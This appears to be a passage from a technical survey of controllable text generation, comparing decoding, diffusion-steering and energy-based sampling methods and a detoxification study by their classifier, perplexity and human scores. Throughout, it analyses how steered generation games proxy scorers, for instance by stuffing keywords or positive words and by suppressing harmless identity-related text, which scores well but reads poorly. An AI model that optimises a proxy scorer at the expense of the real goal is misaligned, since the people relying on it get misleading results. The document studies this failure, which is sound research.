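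The Air-Decoding paper compared methods on sentiment by steering GPT-2 Medium from 15 short prompts, generating 50 positive and 50 negative texts for each. A held-out classifier trained on Yelp reviews measured accuracy, while Air-Decoding's steering models were trained on film reviews. Three annotators rated samples from 1 to 5 for fluency and for how well the text expressed the target sentiment.

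| Method | Accuracy (classifier) | Perplexity | Fluency (people) | Sentiment (people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPLM | 69.1% | 35 | 3.56 | 2.54 |
| GeDi | 94.2% | 170 | 2.60 | 3.38 |
| DExperts | 94.7% | 52 | 3.02 | 3.51 |
| Air-Decoding | 96.8% | 27 | 3.96 | 4.03 |

The classifier scores GeDi, DExperts and Air-Decoding within three percentage points of one another. Human raters saw a much larger difference, even when rating only sentiment. A string of pleasant words is enough for a classifier to label a text positive, but a reader may find no opinion in it. Using a held-out classifier did not solve this, presumably because it had learned to rely on the same words.

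GeDi's result is probably partly due to the settings. Zhong and colleagues ran it at ω = 160 and sampled from the 200 most likely tokens. Krause and colleagues had always taken the single most likely token, with a penalty for repetition. Without sampling, a long list of bad candidates does less harm.

Not every method shows a sharp threshold in the range that people use. Liu and colleagues varied α from −3.4 to 3.4 and found a smooth trade-off between sentiment and fluency. They settled on ±3.2 because, around there, each further loss of fluency brought a smaller gain in sentiment control. Fluency might still collapse at higher values, although removing improbable tokens first should limit the damage.

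Control strengths are not comparable between methods. In the painting example, DExperts' ratio is 10 for "good" and 0.6 for "of", which gives "good" an advantage of nearly 17 to 1 at α = 1. In GeDi's formula, ω must be about 3.2 to produce the same advantage. Dividing by length weakens GeDi's control further, since each new token has less influence on the score as the text grows.

### Is the repair just weaker steering?

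In the example, Air-Decoding's transformation changes the relative probability of "good" and "of" exactly as dividing ω by 2.4 would, so lowering ω could have protected "of" just as well.

The example also doesn't explain why the method works at ω = 140, the strength used in the sentiment experiment. At that setting, the transformed weights favour "good" over "of" by a factor of more than 10²², which no plausible preference of the base model could offset. The pull does weaken later in a text, but this happens with or without the transformation. Air-Decoding does not divide by length, so once a text is clearly positive, its attribute term stays close to 1 whatever word comes next.

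The transformation differs from lowering ω when the words being compared are not equally common. Suppose the positive model gives a rare word a probability of 1 in 100,000 and the negative model gives it 1 in a million. The ratio is ten to one, the same as for "good", so both words start with an attribute term of 0.909. The transformation changes this to 0.667 for "good" and 0.545 for the rare word. Lowering ω could not separate them, because it treats words with equal attribute terms alike. The transformation therefore adds a preference for common words, which becomes enormous when ω is 140. This would help keep out fragments like "enchantively", and a model trained on a few thousand reviews is also most likely to misjudge the ratio for rare words. This explanation is only a conjecture from the formula, and Zhong and colleagues wrote that they had not investigated the fundamental reasons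 their repair works.

Experiments with and without the transformation, over a range of control strengths ω, give some support to the idea that it does more than weaken the steering. Comparing the two at the same ω is not enough, since the transformation weakens the push at any given ω. But as ω increased, perplexity stayed within a stable range and accuracy remained high with the transformation, whereas perplexity kept rising without it. Simply scaling down ω would only have delayed the collapse, though possibly beyond the strengths tested.

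They also compared the 200 most likely tokens under the base model, under the attribute term and under the combination of the two. At high control strength, about 10% of the combined list also appeared on both other lists when they used the transformation, compared with 1% without it. With the transformation, the decoder therefore had about 20 fluent, on-target tokens to choose from, rather than about two.

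The transformation has drawbacks and limits. In a detoxification test, text generated with it was more fluent but also more toxic than text generated without it, so some of the gain in fluency came from weaker steering. Variety fell as ω rose, with the share of distinct three-word sequences dropping from 0.844 at ω = 10 to 0.785 at ω = 140. When Zhong and colleagues trained the attribute models on fewer than 500 texts, perplexity kept rising with ω despite the transformation, but it was stable with more than 1,000. In topic control, fluency collapsed less even without the transformation, so there was less to correct.

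### When low perplexity means worse text

Perplexity detected the collapse of GeDi, whose texts were full of rare fragments, but it is much worse at detecting collapse into repetition.

One baseline in Yang and Klein's experiments was a crude form of weighted decoding that looked only at the next token and added a fixed bonus to the score of every word on a topic list. It often degenerated into repeating the list, even after they had tuned the bonus. Its perplexity was 33.8, better than the unsteered model's 37.1 and FUDGE's 40.7, but human judges rated its fluency 2.50 out of 5, compared with 4.21 for FUDGE in the same comparison.

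Yang and Klein measured success by counting related words that were not on the list, which works much like a held-out scorer. The crude method scored 0.14 on this measure, below the 0.22 of a model with no steering. It had maximised the listed words without staying on topic. The failure also showed in the share of distinct single words, which fell from 0.35 to 0.16.

Kumar, Paria and Tsvetkov (2022), in *Gradient-Based Constrained Sampling from Language Models*, used FUDGE as a baseline for their own method, which samples whole texts at once. FUDGE had a perplexity of 10.3 on a sentiment task, compared with 38.6 for unsteered GPT-2, and 13.0 on a toxicity task, compared with 25.5. Kumar and colleagues took such low values as a sign of repetition and overuse of frequent words, and they ranked methods by how close their perplexity came to the unsteered model's.

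The diversity scores suggest overuse of frequent words more than repetitive loops. On the sentiment task, the share of distinct single words fell from 0.64 to 0.51, while the share of distinct three-word sequences fell only from 0.88 to 0.84. A grammar classifier would not have revealed the problem, since it accepted 94% of FUDGE's texts and 79% of the unsteered model's. Kumar and colleagues did not ask people to rate FUDGE, so it is uncertain how bad these texts were.

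High perplexity can be misleading as well. Yang and Klein also had models complete rhyming couplets from Shakespeare's sonnets, and scored Shakespeare's own lines for comparison. His lines had a perplexity of 334, compared with 44 for the unsteered model's. The model used to measure perplexity was trained on modern English, so it gave his lines low probability.

Perplexity figures are hard to compare across studies, which use different openings, settings, text lengths and measuring models. Occasional extreme texts can also distort the averages. Liu and colleagues gave this as the reason for PPLM's average perplexity of 142 when steering towards positive text, whereas Zhong and colleagues reported 35 for the same method. For GeDi on sentiment, Liu and colleagues measured 58 for positive steering and 84 for negative, Zhong and colleagues measured 170, and Kumar and colleagues measured 269.

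### Repetition in steered diffusion models

In *Steering Without Breaking*, Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026) found the same problem in diffusion language models, a newer type of language model. These models start from fully masked or random text and refine all positions together over many steps, rather than writing from left to right. Steering them therefore means choosing when to intervene as well as how strongly.

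They tested four such models: MDLM and SEDD, with 124 million parameters each, DREAM with 7 billion and LLaDA with 8 billion. They changed the models' internal activations instead of reweighting tokens. To find features that differed between, say, positive and negative reviews, they used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. For each attribute, they shifted the 20 most useful features by α times the average difference.

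The seven tasks covered sentiment, topic and style, alone and in every combination. There were 200 generated texts for each task at each whole-number α from 1 to 20. Classifiers measured the attributes, a separate language model measured perplexity, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated fluency from 1 to 5.

They compared three schedules. The uniform schedule steers equally at every step. The step schedule steers only while most of the attribute normally forms. The adaptive schedule varies the steering strength according to how quickly the attribute's features are growing at that stage. The timing of this growth differs widely between attributes. In MDLM, topic features completed half of their growth within 2% of the steps, while sentiment features took 23%.

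For each schedule, Zhou and colleagues then selected the strength with the highest classifier confidence that still met a minimum standard of quality. The results for LLaDA show why they could not use perplexity as that standard:

| LLaDA | Confidence, one attribute | Perplexity | Judged fluency | Confidence, several attributes | Perplexity | Judged fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 35.1% | 7.1 | 3.56 | 35.1% | 7.1 | 3.56 |
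| Uniform | 95.0% | 35.2 | 2.56 | 84.1% | 5.3 | 2.20 |
| Step | 91.6% | 5.1 | 2.64 | 81.2% | 4.3 | 2.30 |
| Adaptive | 84.8% | 5.5 | 2.97 | 76.5% | 8.7 | 2.75 |

When they steered several attributes at once, the step schedule had the lowest perplexity, well below the unsteered model's, and the adaptive schedule had the highest. But the judge found the adaptive texts the most fluent of the three. Strong steering had made LLaDA repeat itself, which artificially lowered perplexity.

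Across 1,140 combinations of task, method and control strength for each model, perplexity and judged fluency had rank correlations between −0.77 and −0.88 for MDLM, SEDD and DREAM, so lower perplexity went with better text, as expected. For LLaDA the correlation was +0.21. The share of distinct two-word sequences had a correlation of 0.93 with fluency for LLaDA, but no significant relationship with fluency for MDLM. A repetition count therefore can't replace perplexity in general, because it works only where repetition is the main fault.

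An early attempt by Zhou and colleagues to control formality shows how the repetition can arise. They first learned formality features from news articles and reader comments. When they used these features to steer LLaDA as it wrote reviews, the output looped on the phrase "president of the Senate". The features had picked up the vocabulary of formal news instead of formality in general. Learning the features from film reviews avoided the mismatch.

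The fluency judge is fairly coarse. Two of the researchers checked 100 of its ratings and, after discussing their disagreements, accepted 73% of its fluency scores. For texts it had given a middling 3, they accepted 55%. They could see each score as they checked it, which may have made them more lenient.

The adaptive schedule gave equal or better quality than the uniform one in 97.5% of comparisons at the same α. But it uses the full α only at the peak and less at other times, so this comparison has the same weakness as comparing Air-Decoding with and without its transformation at the same ω. Comparing the schedules at equal classifier confidence is fairer, and there the adaptive one gave better quality 82.2% of the time. At equal quality, it gave higher confidence in only 46.7% of comparisons. The benefit also varied by model. On single attributes in MDLM, both schedules reached about 89%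 confidence, with a perplexity of 60 for the adaptive schedule and 86 for the uniform one. In DREAM, where all three attributes form late and at nearly the same time, steering several attributes at once lowered judged fluency from 3.75 to 1.69 under the uniform schedule and to 1.34 under the adaptive one.

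## Sampling whole texts from an energy function

Weighted decoding finalises each word before generating the next, which is partly why it breaks down at high control strength. Three systems from 2022 instead start with a complete text, sometimes a random one, and revise it many times. An early word can then change to suit a later one, and the scorer rates complete drafts rather than partial ones.

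The target is the tilted distribution in its energy form, exp(−E(x))/Z, where E is the weighted sum of penalties. Nobody can compute Z, but Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) works without it. It makes a long series of random changes to the draft, following rules that ensure each text appears with its target probability in the long run. These rules use only the gradient of the energy or the difference in energy between two texts, neither of which depends on Z.

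### Langevin dynamics on stand-ins for words

Qin, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *COLD Decoding*, applied Langevin dynamics to text, a method already common in image generation. Its standard update is

y ← y − η ∇E(y) + √(2η) z

where y is the draft written as a list of numbers, η is the step size and z is fresh Gaussian noise with variance 1. Without the noise, the draft would slide to the nearest minimum of the energy and stay there. With noise of this size and small steps, it keeps moving and spends time in each region in proportion to exp(−E). Multiplying the noise by √β changes the target to exp(−E/β). Reducing the noise therefore has the same effect as multiplying every weight in the energy, including the one for fluency, by 1/β.

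Words have no gradient, so the update needs continuous stand-ins for them. COLD stores a score for every word in the vocabulary at each position and converts the scores into proportions. The models then read a blend of word embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent words inside a language model) in those proportions. PPLM used the same device for a single upcoming token. A run of COLD has four steps:

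1. The base model writes a draft by taking its likeliest token each time, and its scores become the starting point.
2. The program computes the energy of the blended draft. In one task, the draft must link the given opening of a story to its given ending. The energy rewards fluency read forwards and backwards, a high probability for the ending after the draft, and words shared with the ending.
3. The program updates all positions at once and returns to step 2, for 2,000 updates in total.
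4. It converts the stand-ins into real words.

MuCoLa, Kumar and colleagues' method, saves a great deal of memory by storing one embedding per position instead of tens of thousands of scores. It starts from random words and makes up to 250 updates. After each update, it moves each stored embedding to the nearest embedding of a real word, a step called projection.

Both methods reduce the noise as they run. MuCoLa lowers β from 5 to 0.05 over the first 100 updates and keeps it there for the remaining 150. Ignoring projection, β = 0.05 corresponds to a target of exp(−20E), so a text that is twice as probable as another under exp(−E) becomes about a million times as probable. By then the procedure is closer to searching for the single lowest-energy text than to sampling.

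### Low energy, garbled text

Kumar and colleagues added projection because, in preliminary experiments without it, most of the low-energy solutions they found were garbled text. They gave no figures, but the reason is fairly clear. The networks that compute the energy accept any vector as input but were trained only on the embeddings of real tokens, roughly 50,000 points in a space with hundreds of dimensions. The training data doesn't determine the energy between those points, and gradient steps lead to wherever it happens to be low.

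The base model's fluency score also fails here. In PPLM, the base model still generated the words, which limited the damage. In an energy function, the base model only scores text, so the optimiser can find inputs that the model wrongly rates as fluent, just as it can find inputs that a sentiment classifier misrates.

COLD turns its blended stand-ins into words only at the last step. Qin and colleagues reported that taking the highest-scoring word at each position could give disfluent text even with a fluency term in the energy, because the other constraints competed with fluency. They therefore used the base model as a filter. At each position, COLD considers only the k tokens that the base model rates most likely to follow the words chosen so far, and takes the one with the highest score in the draft. In the story task, people rated grammar at 4.38 out of 5 with k = 2, 4.09 with k = 10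 and 3.80 with k = 100. Coherence with the whole story barely changed (2.92, 2.94 and 2.84).

With k = 2, a ten-token draft has only about a thousand possible versions, apart from any keywords that the program adds to the list. The energy can therefore have very little influence on the draft, and the base model finishes the sentence by itself. Much of COLD's fluency probably comes from this restriction on tokens.

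Removing terms from the energy also improved grammar. In a separate test, judges rated grammar 4.17 with all the terms, 4.61 without the term that made the story's ending likely, and 4.54 without the shared-word term. However, coherence fell slightly when either term was removed.

Keyword tasks show a cruder kind of gaming. Given "hand", "sink", "soap" and "wash", COLD wrote "The sink soap is a hand wash soap made from natural ingredients", using all four words as parts of a product name. COLD included 94.5% of the keywords, compared with 91% for NeuroLogic, a search method designed for this task, but people rated its fluency at 2.07 out of 3, compared with 2.53 for NeuroLogic. MuCoLa later did better than COLD on both measures, although one of its texts used "wooded" for the keyword "wood".

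### Metropolis–Hastings with a masked language model

Mireshghallah, Goyal and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2022), in *Mix and Match*, avoided stand-ins altogether by changing one real word at a time. They used BERT, a masked language model, which predicts a blanked-out word from the text on both sides of it. Each step works as follows:

1. The program blanks out a word at a random position.
2. BERT gives a probability for every word that could fill the gap, and the program draws one at random.
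3. The program computes the energy of the new text and decides at random whether to accept the change. If it rejects the change, the old text stays.

The acceptance probability follows the Metropolis–Hastings rule. In its standard form, with π for the target distribution and q(x′ | x) for the probability of proposing text x′ when the current text is x, it is

A = min( 1, π(x′) q(x | x′) / ( π(x) q(x′ | x) ) )

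Substituting exp(−E) for π and BERT's probabilities b for q gives

A = min( 1, exp( E(x) − E(x′) ) · b(old word) / b(new word) )

Suppose a new word lowers the energy by 2, and BERT gives it a probability of 0.2 and the old word 0.01. The acceptance ratio is e² × 0.01/0.2, or about 0.37, so the program accepts the change 37% of the time. If it accepted every change that lowered the energy, the text would fill with words to which BERT gives high probability. The factor of 0.01/0.2 corrects for that.

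For new text, the energy is BERT's measure of how well each word fits, plus a weighted classifier score. Editing tasks add a penalty for each changed word. Since the method needs no gradients, a scorer can be anything that returns a number for a text, even a word count. The program goes through all the word positions 8 to 15 times.

The classifier scores only drafts made of real words, so it never receives the garbled stand-ins for words that gradient methods produce, but it can still misclassify real text.

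### High marks from one scorer, lower marks from another

Mireshghallah and colleagues generated positive and negative texts from 14 openings, with 20 texts for each combination of opening and sentiment. At 20 tokens, the classifier used in the energy function detected the target sentiment in 96.3% of the texts, but a held-out classifier detected it in only 65.9%. The gap between the two classifiers was 29 percentage points at 12 tokens and 25 at 50.

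Some of this gap has nothing to do with optimisation. PPLM used neither classifier, yet its texts from the same openings scored 74.5% and 57.6% on the same two classifiers, a gap of 17 points. With that gap as a baseline, optimisation accounts for perhaps 13 of Mix and Match's 30 points, though this estimate is crude because the texts differ in other ways. Mix and Match also scored eight points higher than PPLM on the held-out classifier, so part of its gain was real.

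Fluency measures were biased in the same way. Each method looked more fluent under the language model it uses, which is BERT for Mix and Match and GPT-2 for PPLM. At 20 tokens, Mix and Match had a perplexity of 167 under GPT-2, nearly three times PPLM's 61. Yet in a human evaluation that did not cover sentiment, people found Mix and Match's text more fluent in 63% of comparisons at that length, though they slightly preferred PPLM's at 50 tokens.

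The clearest case of gaming comes from an editing task about agency, meaning how far a sentence presents a character as active. One edit turned "mary needed new shoes" into "mary got new shoes". Mireshghallah and colleagues measured success with a trained classifier and a published list of verbs that imply agency, and put each measure into the energy in turn. They also varied whether the sampler could change only a single verb marked in advance or every word.

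| Measure in the energy | Words open to change | Success by classifier | Success by word list |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original text) | None | 7.5% | 9.8% |
| Classifier | One verb | 81.1% | 70.8% |
| Classifier | All | 96.5% | 69.0% |
| Word list | One verb | 32.4% | 64.8% |
| Word list | All | 23.1% | 86.0% |

Each measure was high when the sampler optimised it and lower when it did not. Comparing the rows for one verb and for all words is more revealing. With the classifier in the energy, the extra freedom raised its score by 15 points while the word-list score fell by two. With the word list in the energy, the extra freedom raised the list's score by 21 points, and the classifier's fell by nine. More room to search improved the proxy score and made the other measure worse, which is what over-optimisation predicts. (Putting both measures into the energy brought both to about 90%, but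 then neither was held out.)

The word list is easy to satisfy because one verb from it may be enough, wherever that verb appears. Some edits also lost the original meaning. For example, "Whitney is going to fail her test" became "whitney is set to get her test".

Differences in training data can produce such gaps even when the sampler isn't exploiting the classifier that steers it. Kumar and colleagues steered MuCoLa with a classifier trained on film reviews and measured 84.6% success with a held-out classifier also trained on film reviews, but 77.5% with one trained on Yelp reviews of businesses. When they steered with a Yelp classifier instead, the two figures were 83.0% and 83.6%. This explanation is weaker for Mix and Match, because both of its sentiment classifiers were trained on Yelp reviews. The two gave almost the same result, 83.7% and 85.6%, on sentences that people had rewritten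 to reverse their sentiment.

Sometimes the held-out scorer is faulty. When Mix and Match rewrote informal sentences formally, a held-out classifier accepted only 23% of the results. But it accepted only 9% of the formal versions written by people, so it was of little use for judging this task. A low held-out score is evidence of gaming only if the scorer rates text known to be good highly.

### A threshold in place of a weight

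With a weighted energy, there is always something to gain by pushing the scorer further. At a control strength of 100, moving a text from 99% to 99.9% likely to be positive is worth as much as making it two and a half times as probable under the base model. Kumar and colleagues also found weights hard to choose when scorers use different scales. In MuCoLa they replaced each weight with a threshold. The user requires f(x) ≤ ε, where f is a penalty such as −log p(a | x), and asks for text from the base model subject to that condition. The energy is

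E(x) = −log p(x) + λ ( f(x) − ε )

where λ is a Lagrange multiplier, a weight that the program adjusts during the run. It starts at zero, and each adjustment is

λ ← max( 0, λ + α ( f(x) − ε ) )

where α is here the size of the adjustment. While the draft fails the test, λ grows and pushes harder. Once the draft passes, λ shrinks towards zero. At zero only −log p(x) remains, and a still higher classifier score earns nothing.

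This gives some protection against a scorer's blind spots. In the earlier example, faulty texts made up a thousandth of the base model's output but received 96% of the probability at a control strength of 2. If all the faulty texts and a tenth of ordinary texts pass a threshold, the faulty ones make up only 1% of the texts that pass, however high they score. But the protection depends on a lenient threshold. If only one ordinary text in 10,000 passes, the faulty ones make up 91%.

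The multiplier λ may also fail to reach zero in time. Suppose the threshold is 90% and α = 1. A draft that the classifier rates at 50% raises λ by 0.59, but one rated at 95% lowers it by only 0.05. MuCoLa normally adjusts λ every 20 updates, or about a dozen times in a full run. The problem is less serious because a final step selects, from the drafts that passed, the one with the highest probability under the base model. If no draft stabilises, even after restarts, the program returns an ordinary sample from the base model, which may fail the test.

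### Does the threshold avoid the cost in fluency?

Kumar and colleagues wrote that MuCoLa, unlike the methods they compared it with, does not trade fluency for control. They tested this on 100 prompts by tightening the limit on a toxicity classifier's output from 0.5 to 0.01. The share of prompts for which a separate scorer rated at least one of 25 continuations toxic fell from 27% to 9%. Perplexity also fell, from 32.1 to 28.8, and a grammar classifier accepted about 87% of the texts at both settings.

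Human judgements of 20-token texts are mostly consistent with the claim. Judges compared MuCoLa with DExperts, the weighted-decoding method that steers with two language models. On the toxicity task, 22.5% of ratings favoured MuCoLa for fluency, 23% favoured DExperts, and the rest were ties. On the sentiment task, the fluency figures were 7.8% and 10%, and more ratings favoured MuCoLa than DExperts for positivity and for staying on topic.

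But the texts in these tests were short, and in the toxicity test the share of distinct words also fell slightly, from 0.58 to 0.55, as the limit tightened. The drawback is clear in longer texts. The table shows positive-sentiment results for both methods with scorers trained on film reviews. A held-out classifier trained on 15 datasets measured the accuracy.

| Length | Method | Judged positive | Perplexity | Distinct two-word sequences |
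|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | Unsteered | 61.3% | 38.6 | 0.90 |
| 20 tokens | MuCoLa | 88.0% | 27.9 | 0.81 |
| 20 tokens | DExperts | 95.4% | 55.4 | 0.89 |
| 50 tokens | Unsteered | 61.3% | 36.3 | 0.92 |
| 50 tokens | MuCoLa | 91.3% | 15.3 | 0.68 |
| 50 tokens | DExperts | 99.5% | 39.5 | 0.91 |

By Kumar and colleagues' own standard, closeness to the unsteered model's perplexity, MuCoLa wins at 20 tokens and loses badly at 50, where DExperts also has better control and far more variety. The grammar classifier accepted 73% of MuCoLa's longer texts, compared with 78% of the unsteered model's and 89% of DExperts'. One of MuCoLa's 50-token samples contains the words "I was a big fan of the" twice and the title "The Big Lebowski" twice. (With two sentiment classifiers at once, MuCoLa had better control, but its variety also fell.)

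Kumar and colleagues acknowledged the repetition and loss of variety, and noted that language models give repetitive text unusually high probability, especially at greater lengths, and that their method is designed to find high-probability text. That explanation fits poorly with the aim of sampling, because a true sample from the base model, even one restricted to positive texts, should be about as surprising as the base model's ordinary output. MuCoLa's low perplexity suggests that its texts are too probable. The low noise and the selection of the most likely draft would both have that effect, and neither involves the sentiment classifier.

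### Is the energy wrong, or the sampler?

Two papers from 2023 traced part of the trouble to the sampling algorithms. Amini, Du and Cotterell (2023) argued in *Structured Voronoi Sampling* that neither COLD nor MuCoLa is a valid MCMC method, so running either for longer would not make it correct. Six months later, Du, Amini and colleagues (2023) gave the reasons in more detail in *Principled Gradient-based Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Text Generation*.

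COLD samples from a distribution over blends, so how often it produces a real word depends on the energy across all the blends that end up as that word. This can differ greatly from the energy at the word itself. MuCoLa uses the gradient only at real words, and those gradients do not determine how the energies of two words compare. For example, suppose a vocabulary has two words, at −1 and +1 on a line. One energy function is 0 at both words. Another is 0 at −1 and 5 at +1, with a hill between them. The correct probability of the word at +1 is 50% under the first function and 0.7% under the second, but MuCoLa would behave identically under both if the gradient is zero at each word.

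Structured Voronoi Sampling spreads each word's probability over the region of space nearest to that word. This requires assuming that all these regions have equal volume under a Gaussian measure, which Du and colleagues called unrealistic for language models.

One test of the samplers used a toy language with two words, small enough to calculate the correct distribution exactly. COLD's distribution was far off. MuCoLa's came close at some step sizes but never matched it. A second test ran the samplers on GPT-2 with no attribute scorer. MuCoLa's energy fell at first but never settled at the average for ordinary GPT-2 text. Because there was no scorer, this error could only come from the sampler.

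Their remedy combines gradients with the Metropolis–Hastings test. It proposes only real words, with probability

q(x′ | x) ∝ exp( −½ ∇E(x) · (x′ − x) − ‖x′ − x‖ₚᵖ / 2α )

where x and x′ are lists of embeddings and α now sets the step size. The first term favours words that the gradient predicts will lower the energy. The second favours words close to the current ones, where that prediction is more reliable. Several positions can change at once, and the acceptance test then corrects for errors in the prediction. For a simple class of energy functions, the test becomes unnecessary as the steps shrink to nothing, but Du and colleagues proved that the time needed then grows exponentially. A hybrid version switches to changing one word at a time as the text settles down.

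The comparison of control used generated restaurant reviews about seven types of food, with 20 reviews of 20 tokens for each type. A classifier that played no part in the sampling measured success.

| Method | On target | Perplexity | Distinct words | Distinct two-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 12% | 5.1 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| MuCoLa, fixed weight | 58% | 33.1 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| Structured Voronoi Sampling | 92% | 13.9 | 0.22 | 0.37 |
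| Du and colleagues' hybrid | 99% | 5.2 | 0.20 | 0.44 |

The hybrid had better control and fluency than either earlier sampler. If the low-energy texts had been bad, sampling more accurately should not have helped, so the earlier problems in this task came mainly from the samplers. The task was easy, though. The base model had been fine-tuned on restaurant reviews, and a few words are enough to identify a type of food, so the classifier had little opportunity to err. No humans rated the texts. The comparison also does not test MuCoLa's remedy, because Du and colleagues gave MuCoLa a fixed weight instead of a threshold. MuCoLa's perplexity was high here but too low in its own paper. The hybrid's texts were also less varied, although some loss of variety is natural when 20 reviews all concern, say, Italian food.

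In Mix and Match, by contrast, two sentiment classifiers disagreed by 30 points, and part of that gap must come from the energy function. The method's acceptance test gives it the correct distribution in the long run, but even an exact sampler produces texts that the classifier in the energy function overrates, as often as the energy makes them probable.

In practice, Mix and Match's runs are too short to produce exact samples. Forristal, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2023), in *A Block Metropolis-Hastings Sampler for Controllable Energy-based Text Generation*, measured the error on a target that can be sampled exactly, a language model paraphrasing one fixed sentence. After 130 single-word changes, the texts' energies were further from those of 1,000 exact samples than after ten steps of the paper's own method, in which a larger language model rewrites the whole sentence. A sampler that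 changes one word at a time gets stuck because good texts are often separated by bad ones. To turn "How are you?" into "How art thou?", it must pass through "How art you?", which it will probably reject. Qin and colleagues similarly criticised Mix and Match for tending to stay close to its starting text.

Forristal and colleagues reported success rates of 91% for their sampler and 8% for Mix and Match at rewriting informal sentences formally. But the 91% was measured with the same classifier they used in their energy function. Drawing 100 rewrites from the same language model and keeping the one with the lowest energy reached 88%, so most of the gain may have come from better proposals. They also changed the acceptance rule to stop the sampler from getting stuck, which removed the sampler's guarantee of correctness, and they kept the lowest-energy text from ten runs. They noted that their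 method still needs an accurate energy function.

A more accurate sampler therefore helps when low energy corresponds to good text, as it seems to in the restaurant task. If the scorer fails to detect some faults, a sampler that stays near ordinary text may do less harm than one that explores thoroughly. COLD's filter overrides the energy in favour of the base model's most likely words, and the grammar scores were best when the filter was strictest.

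### Samplers since 2025

*Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) uses a hard constraint instead of a learned scorer. It runs Metropolis–Hastings over texts that satisfy the constraint, so every draft is valid and the distribution is still guaranteed to approach the base model's own distribution over valid texts. The method can generate varied inputs for testing software. A program can check such a constraint exactly, so there are no scoring errors to exploit, although the constraint can still omit something the user cares about.

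*Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) targets the same kind of distribution as the 2022 systems, the base model's probability multiplied by a score for the finished text. Sequential Monte Carlo extends many drafts in parallel from left to right, weights them, and copies the promising ones while dropping others. The resulting estimate is biased with any finite number of drafts, but the error disappears as the number grows, a guarantee that MuCoLa lacks however long it runs.

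Langevin methods still trade accuracy for speed. *Scaling Transformer Energy-based Models For High Quality Image Synthesis* (2026) uses a fixed number of updates and tunes the noise separately from the step size, and it describes the sampler as efficient but biased. *OpenEBFM* (2026) builds the energy into the language model. The model starts from random numbers, follows the gradient to an internal state with low energy, then generates the next tokens from that state. The developers left out the noise because training was more stable without it, so this step searches for low energy instead of sampling. Unlike a sentiment classifier added afterwards, however, the energy function is trained as part of the model, so its training has at least included the kind of states that the search produces.

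## Removing toxicity with a toxicity classifier: fluent text, lost content

Steering a model away from toxic language can do harm that no single output reveals, unlike most of the cases so far, where readers could see loops, stray fragments or broken grammar. If a classifier wrongly gives high toxicity scores to harmless texts about gay people, a procedure that lowers the score will produce fewer such texts, though everything it does produce may still read well. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind looked for such losses in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021).

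### Three ways to lower one score

Their base model had 1.4 billion parameters and was trained on C4, a large collection of web pages. They measured toxicity with Perspective API, a classifier that Google's Jigsaw unit trained on online comments. Toxic language here means language that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone likely to leave a discussion. The score, from 0 to 1, estimates the probability that a text is toxic, so a text scoring 0.9 is not necessarily nastier than one scoring 0.6.

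The first intervention changed the training data. Welbl and colleagues scored every document in C4 with Perspective API, removed those above a threshold and trained a new model on the rest. The strictest threshold, 0.05, left 22% of the documents. The second intervention filtered finished samples. The program drew up to four continuations and stopped at the first that a separate classifier scored below 0.01. If none passed, it kept the least toxic of the four. The third was PPLM, which followed the gradient of another small toxicity classifier.

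For each prompt, the models generated 25 continuations, each 20 tokens long. The table shows how often at least one of the 25 scored above 0.5.

| Model | No prompt | Non-toxic prompt | Toxic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 16% | 44% | 87% |
| Training data filtered at 0.05 | 4% | 17% | 41% |
| Least toxic of up to four samples | 1% | 5% | 31% |
| PPLM | 5% | 25% | 76% |
| All three | 0% | 1% | 8% |

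Simple resampling beat both other methods, and combining the methods brought the toxicity score close to zero. The first intervention also used Perspective API to select its training data, so the API was not a held-out scorer there. The other two used different classifiers, but these were also trained on online comments and could easily make the same mistakes.

### What still scored as toxic

Welbl and colleagues then had people rate 300 continuations for each setting, with at least three raters per text. High automatic scores had become rare, so they included more high-scoring texts and corrected for this when averaging. Human ratings of toxicity also fell, so the improvement was real, and settings with lower automatic scores generally had lower human ones.

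The agreement broke down among texts that still scored high. After strong intervention, raters found most of the texts above 0.75 harmless. For toxic prompts, the rank correlation between the score and human ratings within this band was 0.65 for the standard model and 0.13 for the most heavily filtered one. (With all three methods combined, only three texts in the sample scored that high, so the result for that setting means little.)

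Some of the errors look absurd. Seven examples that scored between 0.81 and 0.95 include a description of a beer, a passage about salmon and oysters, and an advertisement for double-bass lessons. Five of the seven contain a word such as "spiciness" or "spiccato", which may have caused the high score because it begins with the same letters as a slur for Hispanic people.

Other classifier errors were associated with identity terms. Among outputs that scored above 0.5 for toxicity, 30.2% of those from the most heavily filtered model contained the word "gay", compared with 4.1% of those from the standard model. For "muslim", the shares were 11.7% and 3.9%. One of the researchers read 50 flagged texts and judged 32% to be false positives, 34% toxic and 34% unclear. One harmless text that recommended a city for "a gay and lesbian weekend break" scored 0.80.

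These shares do not show that the filtered model wrote more about gay people or learned to exploit the classifier. Suppose 1,000 texts include 100 toxic ones and 10 harmless ones that the classifier wrongly flags. A method that removes 95 of the toxic texts and none of the harmless ones raises the share of false positives among flagged texts from 9% to 67%, even though it has made no mistakes. But most of the remaining toxicity score now comes from harmless texts, so further optimisation to lower it will mainly remove those.

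When a toxicity scorer wrongly rates a topic as toxic, steering avoids that topic, so the output contains no evidence of the mistake. This is a less familiar form of over-optimisation. In the more familiar form, a scorer overrates certain text and steering produces more of it, as when a sentiment scorer overrates strings of pleasant words and steering fills the output with them.

### Fluent text, narrower coverage

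Raters saw almost no loss of quality. On a scale from 0 to 1, grammar and comprehensibility averaged 0.97 or 0.98 in every setting. Consistency with the prompt averaged between 0.89 and 0.96, compared with 0.92 for the standard model. PPLM's results are somewhat inflated because Welbl and colleagues discarded its most repetitive samples before the rating.

They measured loss per token, the natural logarithm of perplexity, on existing texts to find out what the models could no longer write well. The strictest filter raised the loss to about that of a model less than a third of the size. Accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell from 50.1% to 34.9%, below the smaller model's 41.9%. Loss rose by 0.9 on the documents most likely to be toxic, as intended, but also by 0.17 on those least likely to be toxic.

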